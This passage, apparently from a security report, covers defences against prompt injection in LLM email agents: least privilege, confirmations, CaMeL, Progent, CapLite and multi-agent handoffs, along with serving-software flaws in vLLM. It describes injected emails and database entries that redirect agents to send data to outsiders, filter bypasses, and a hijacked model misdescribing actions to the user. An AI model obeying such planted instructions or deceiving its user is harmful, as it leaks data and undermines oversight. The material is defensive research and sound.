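| Hash | The file matches the one the publisher fingerprinted | Whether the publisher is trustworthy |
| Signature | Someone with the developer's key approved this exact file | Whether that person was honest, or had stolen the key |
| Signed provenance record | What the signer says went into the file, and who made it | Whether the training data contained poison |

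These checks would detect a stranger's change to the chat template in a developer's signed file. They wouldn't help if the operator checked the file against a hash from the same stranger. They also wouldn't have detected the xz backdoor, because the person who planted it had permission to publish the release.

Compressing a model changes almost every byte, so even an honest volunteer's compressed copy won't match the developer's hash. The developer could solve this by publishing and signing its own compressed versions. Careful operators could also compress the original themselves. If the conversion software gives the same result every time, other people can repeat the conversion to confirm that a volunteer's file is genuine.

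Outsiders usually can't repeat the original training in this way, and even a perfect record of the training data wouldn't prove that the data was safe. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists contained only numbers, and a valid hash would have confirmed only that the numbers hadn't changed.

SLSA is a standard for recording how software was built and protecting that record with cryptography. Fogel and colleagues say open models have nothing equivalent for templates. Customers of closed models usually have no file to check, so they depend on the provider to keep such records and to be truthful about them.

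Fine-tuning also produces a new file, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The operator can sign that file and record the original model, the template and every dataset used. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the operator can use this record to identify which assistants to switch off.

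## How much protection can come from outside the model

Controls outside the model can stop a hijacked email assistant from writing to a stranger, whichever backend it uses. The choice between an open-weight and a closed backend therefore matters less for an operator with good controls. But strict controls block many useful tasks, and they don't protect what the assistant says in its messages and summaries. Operators who run open-weight models themselves also have more software to secure.

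Outside controls matter because even the most resistant models fail if attackers keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The paper concludes that ordinary code should decide what an agent may do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues have a stake in that conclusion because they work at LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind.

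### Fewer permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need a tool for sending it. If Nate's note works, the model may still output a request to send a message, but the software has no way to send it. An assistant that writes replies can save them as drafts, and one that has to send them itself can be limited to a fixed list of addresses.

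Code outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a hijacked model can ignore a rule in its prompt.

A fixed list is often too crude, since a user may want to write to a new customer today and to nobody outside the company tomorrow. A system called Progent has a language model write a policy for each request, and code then checks every tool call against that policy. Its developers reported that this cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%.

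When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They also handwrote a single attack meant to trick the model that writes the policy. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

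### Asking the user first

Nobody can take back a profit forecast once the assistant has emailed it to a stranger. The software can hold such a message until the user approves it. It should show the user the actual address and text, because a hijacked model could misdescribe them.

People who get too many approval requests stop reading them. Suppose the assistant sends 50 emails a day. If it asks about all of them, the user will probably start approving them automatically. If it asks only about addresses the user has never written to, there may be two requests a day, and an attacker's address will stand out. But that rule wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's Atlas test, because it went to the user's own chief executive.

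### Separating the plan from the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the forecast in Dana's latest email and send it to Bob, whose address the user provides.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that gets Dana's email, extracts the forecast and sends it to Bob.
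2. Ordinary code runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the forecast.
4. The code labels the forecast with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
5. Before sending anything, the code checks the labels against the operator's rules. One rule might be that figures from internal email can go only to colleagues.

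If Dana's email also contains an instruction to send the forecast to an attacker, the second model may follow it, but it can only return text. The program already specifies a single message to Bob, though the attacker could still make the forecast wrong.

The labels help when the plan uses information from an email. If the user asks the assistant to use whatever address Dana gives, an attacker could change the address without changing the plan. The label shows that the address came from an email, so the code can refuse to use it or ask the user. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL can block.

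In the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every attack of the kind it covers. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its developers also found that information could leak indirectly. For example, an attacker might learn a private fact from whether the program stops with an error.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five closed models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

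| Backend | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL narrowed the gap between the best and worst backends from 36 percentage points to half a point. This is good evidence that a well-built agent can withstand attacks even when its backend is easy to fool. But the attacks were a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any outside protection, so the test provides little evidence about stronger attacks.

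The backend still affected how much work the agents could do. On a separate set of professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write its whole program before it sees any results, which is harder for weaker models. The operator also has to document in advance exactly what each tool returns.

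### When agents instruct each other

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited how agents pass work to each other. In one demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents to send Julie a summary of some job applications. One agent read the database, a second wrote the summary and a third sent it. An entry in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

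The first two agents kept to their plans, but the second put the summary, including the hostile order, into its instructions to the third. The third agent's planning model treated those instructions as a user's request and added an email to the outsider. Passing instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack on all five models, but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

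Extra agents can also be dangerous simply because each one gives an attacker another chance to succeed. In Jamshidi and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw, the chance of a compromise rose from 24% with one agent to 86% with seven, when any one of them could trigger an action. That is close to the 85% (1 − 0.76^7) expected if each agent had an independent 24% chance of being fooled. An operator could easily lose more security by adding agents this way than it gains by choosing a better backend.

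### When a small model writes the rules

CaMeL and Progent rely on a model to write the program or policy that the code enforces. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested whether open-weight models can do this well enough. It used 15 models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and ran 13,935 attacks against each defence. Two of the other defences, IPIGuard and DRIFT, have the agent's model plan its tool calls in advance.

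| Defence | Models on which an attack succeeded | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 2,322 | 50.2% |
| Progent | 14 | 676 | 40.6% |
| IPIGuard | 13 | 435 | 35.7% |
| DRIFT | 11 | 214 | 34.9% |
| CaMeL | 3 | 20 | 27.2% |
| CapLite | 0 | 0 | 29.0% |

Progent's policies let some attacks through and blocked legitimate actions. CaMeL usually failed safely. Depending on the model, its programs failed to run in up to 68% of cases, so the agent didn't complete the task, but the attacker gained nothing.

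With Progent, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% on the largest. The larger models were more likely to follow injected instructions, and the policies they wrote didn't make up for it.

CapLite, the researchers' own design, doesn't let the model write any rules. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the date of the next board meeting to a particular address. A planning model that sees only the request commits the assistant to sending one message. The assistant can look through the calendar and emails, but nothing it reads can add another action. Before the message goes out, ordinary code checks that the recipient's address appears in the user's request. Nate's address doesn't, so the assistant can't write to him even if his note fools the model.

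The same check covers amounts of money, files and web addresses. If the user mentions Dana by name and her address appears only in a contact list, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

The absence of successful attacks is limited evidence of CapLite's security, because the main test used one fixed style of attack. The stronger argument is that CapLite's guarantee doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. The final check and the restriction on planning both help block them. On eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without the final check, and 53 succeeded when the planning model could add actions after reading outside material.

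CapLite completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent, mostly because small models plan badly. In 43% of its failures on ordinary tasks, the plan had a wrong or missing action. Unanswered requests for confirmation caused only 8%. A stronger backend might do much better, but Xu and colleagues tested none of the leading open-weight models and ran all their tests on AgentDojo.

### What an attacker can still change

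CapLite controls which actions the assistant takes and whom they affect, but not the text of its messages. If the user asks the assistant to send Dana a summary of the week's email, a malicious email could get the model to add a phishing link or a confidential figure. CapLite would allow the message because Dana is the right recipient.

A hostile email could also change the time of a meeting, influence what the assistant reads next or distort its answer to the user. The fake marketing email in the prompt injection arena could still get the model to leave an urgent message out of its summary. The only aim of one AgentDojo attack is to get a certain sentence into the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues left this attack out of their count because CapLite doesn't defend against it, and the agent repeated the sentence in the case they describe. CaMeL's developers don't claim to prevent misleading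 text either.

Both designs also trust whatever the user types, so text copied from a hostile email into a request gets the same authority as the user's own words.

### Tasks that depend on what an email contains

The most serious objection to these designs is that people use agents because agents can act on what they read. A user might ask an agent to handle customer complaints without knowing what the customers want or what the agent will have to do.

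Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo mostly misses this problem, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the agent to log in first.

Defences that rely on an initial plan did badly on these tasks. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of them. Several researchers developed both AgentDyn and DRIFT, a competitor to CaMeL, but they acknowledge that every defence performed poorly, including their own. Agents using two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, completed almost no tasks because the filters couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

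A plan can specify in advance different actions for different emails. For example, the user could tell the assistant to forward invoices to the accounts department, file newsletters and save draft replies to everything else. Under CaMeL, an email can affect which of these actions the assistant takes but can't add a new one. An attacker could still get a fake invoice forwarded to the accounts department, where someone might pay it, but he couldn't get the assistant to forward the company's email to him.

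The model still has to decide what counts as an invoice, and a backend that is harder to fool will make fewer mistakes. But the choice of backend matters little when the assistant has a narrow job and limited permissions. It matters much more when an agent has to choose its actions based on emails, web pages or project files, because developers can't list every acceptable action in code beforehand.

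### Who supplies the outer layers

An operator can put permissions, confirmations and a CaMeL-style design around either kind of backend. The main differences are in the filters and the software that runs the model.

| Layer | Closed model used through an interface | Open-weight model on the operator's machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter for hostile text | The provider usually includes one and keeps it updated; the operator can add another | The operator chooses, runs and updates it |
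| Permissions and confirmations | The operator sets them up | The operator sets them up |
| Software that runs the model | The provider secures it | The operator secures it |

A company that buys a finished assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, depends on the provider for most of the protection outside the model and may not be able to add its own checks.

A filter supplied by the provider is convenient but not necessarily reliable. Nasr and colleagues bypassed both PromptGuard, which operators can download, and Model Armor, a Google service, more than 90% of the time.

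### Flaws in the software that runs the model

People who run open-weight models usually load them with programs such as llama.cpp or vLLM. *Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, examines 50 security advisories published up to June 2025 for popular open-source AI applications and the programs that serve their models. The serving programs accounted for 29 of the advisories, including 18 for vLLM and nine for llama.cpp. Ten of these 29 flaws could make a server stop working, and seven could let an attacker run code on it. A malicious model file could trigger some of the flaws, so an operator could be attacked just by loading a stranger's model.

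The flaws in serving programs lasted an average of 504 days from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of a fix, compared with 234 days for the applications. These figures include the time before anyone knew about the flaws, so they don't measure how quickly developers responded. For about half of the serving flaws, Gomez-Rangel and colleagues had to assume that the flaw had existed since the program's first release, which probably makes the 504-day average too high.

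A serious vulnerability in vLLM followed in February 2026. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* says an attacker could take over a vLLM server, without logging in, by sending it a link to a malicious video. It also says people download vLLM more than three million times a month. An email assistant that passed linked videos to its model could have delivered the link to a server that outsiders couldn't reach directly.

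Orca Security advised operators of video models to install version 0.14.1 immediately, although nobody had publicly confirmed an attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rated the flaw critical and offered no adequate workaround. Part of the problem was in a separate program for decoding images, which operators might not have known they were using.

Version 0.14.1 had a serious flaw of its own. Operators can set vLLM not to run code that comes with a downloaded model, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* explains that vLLM ignored this setting when loading Kimi K2.5 or Nemotron-VL models. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* calls this an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws. In June, NIST's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) recorded another way for a malicious model to run code on a vLLM server, though only in one uncommon mode.

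Closed providers' serving software surely has flaws too, but outsiders rarely get to count them.

An attacker who controls the model's server can also get around some of the defenses outside the model. CaMeL assumes that the planning model's program reflects what the user wanted, and the attacker could replace that program. CapLite's final check would still limit whom the assistant could write to, if it ran on a different machine.

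Many operators don't put a login on their servers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI services exposed to the internet, only 2% of which required a login at the web level. Attackers have started to look for such systems. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes break-ins through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from applications to models. The attackers stole login details and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Companies use LiteLLM with closed models too, so those that rent a closed model still need to secure the software between it and their applications.
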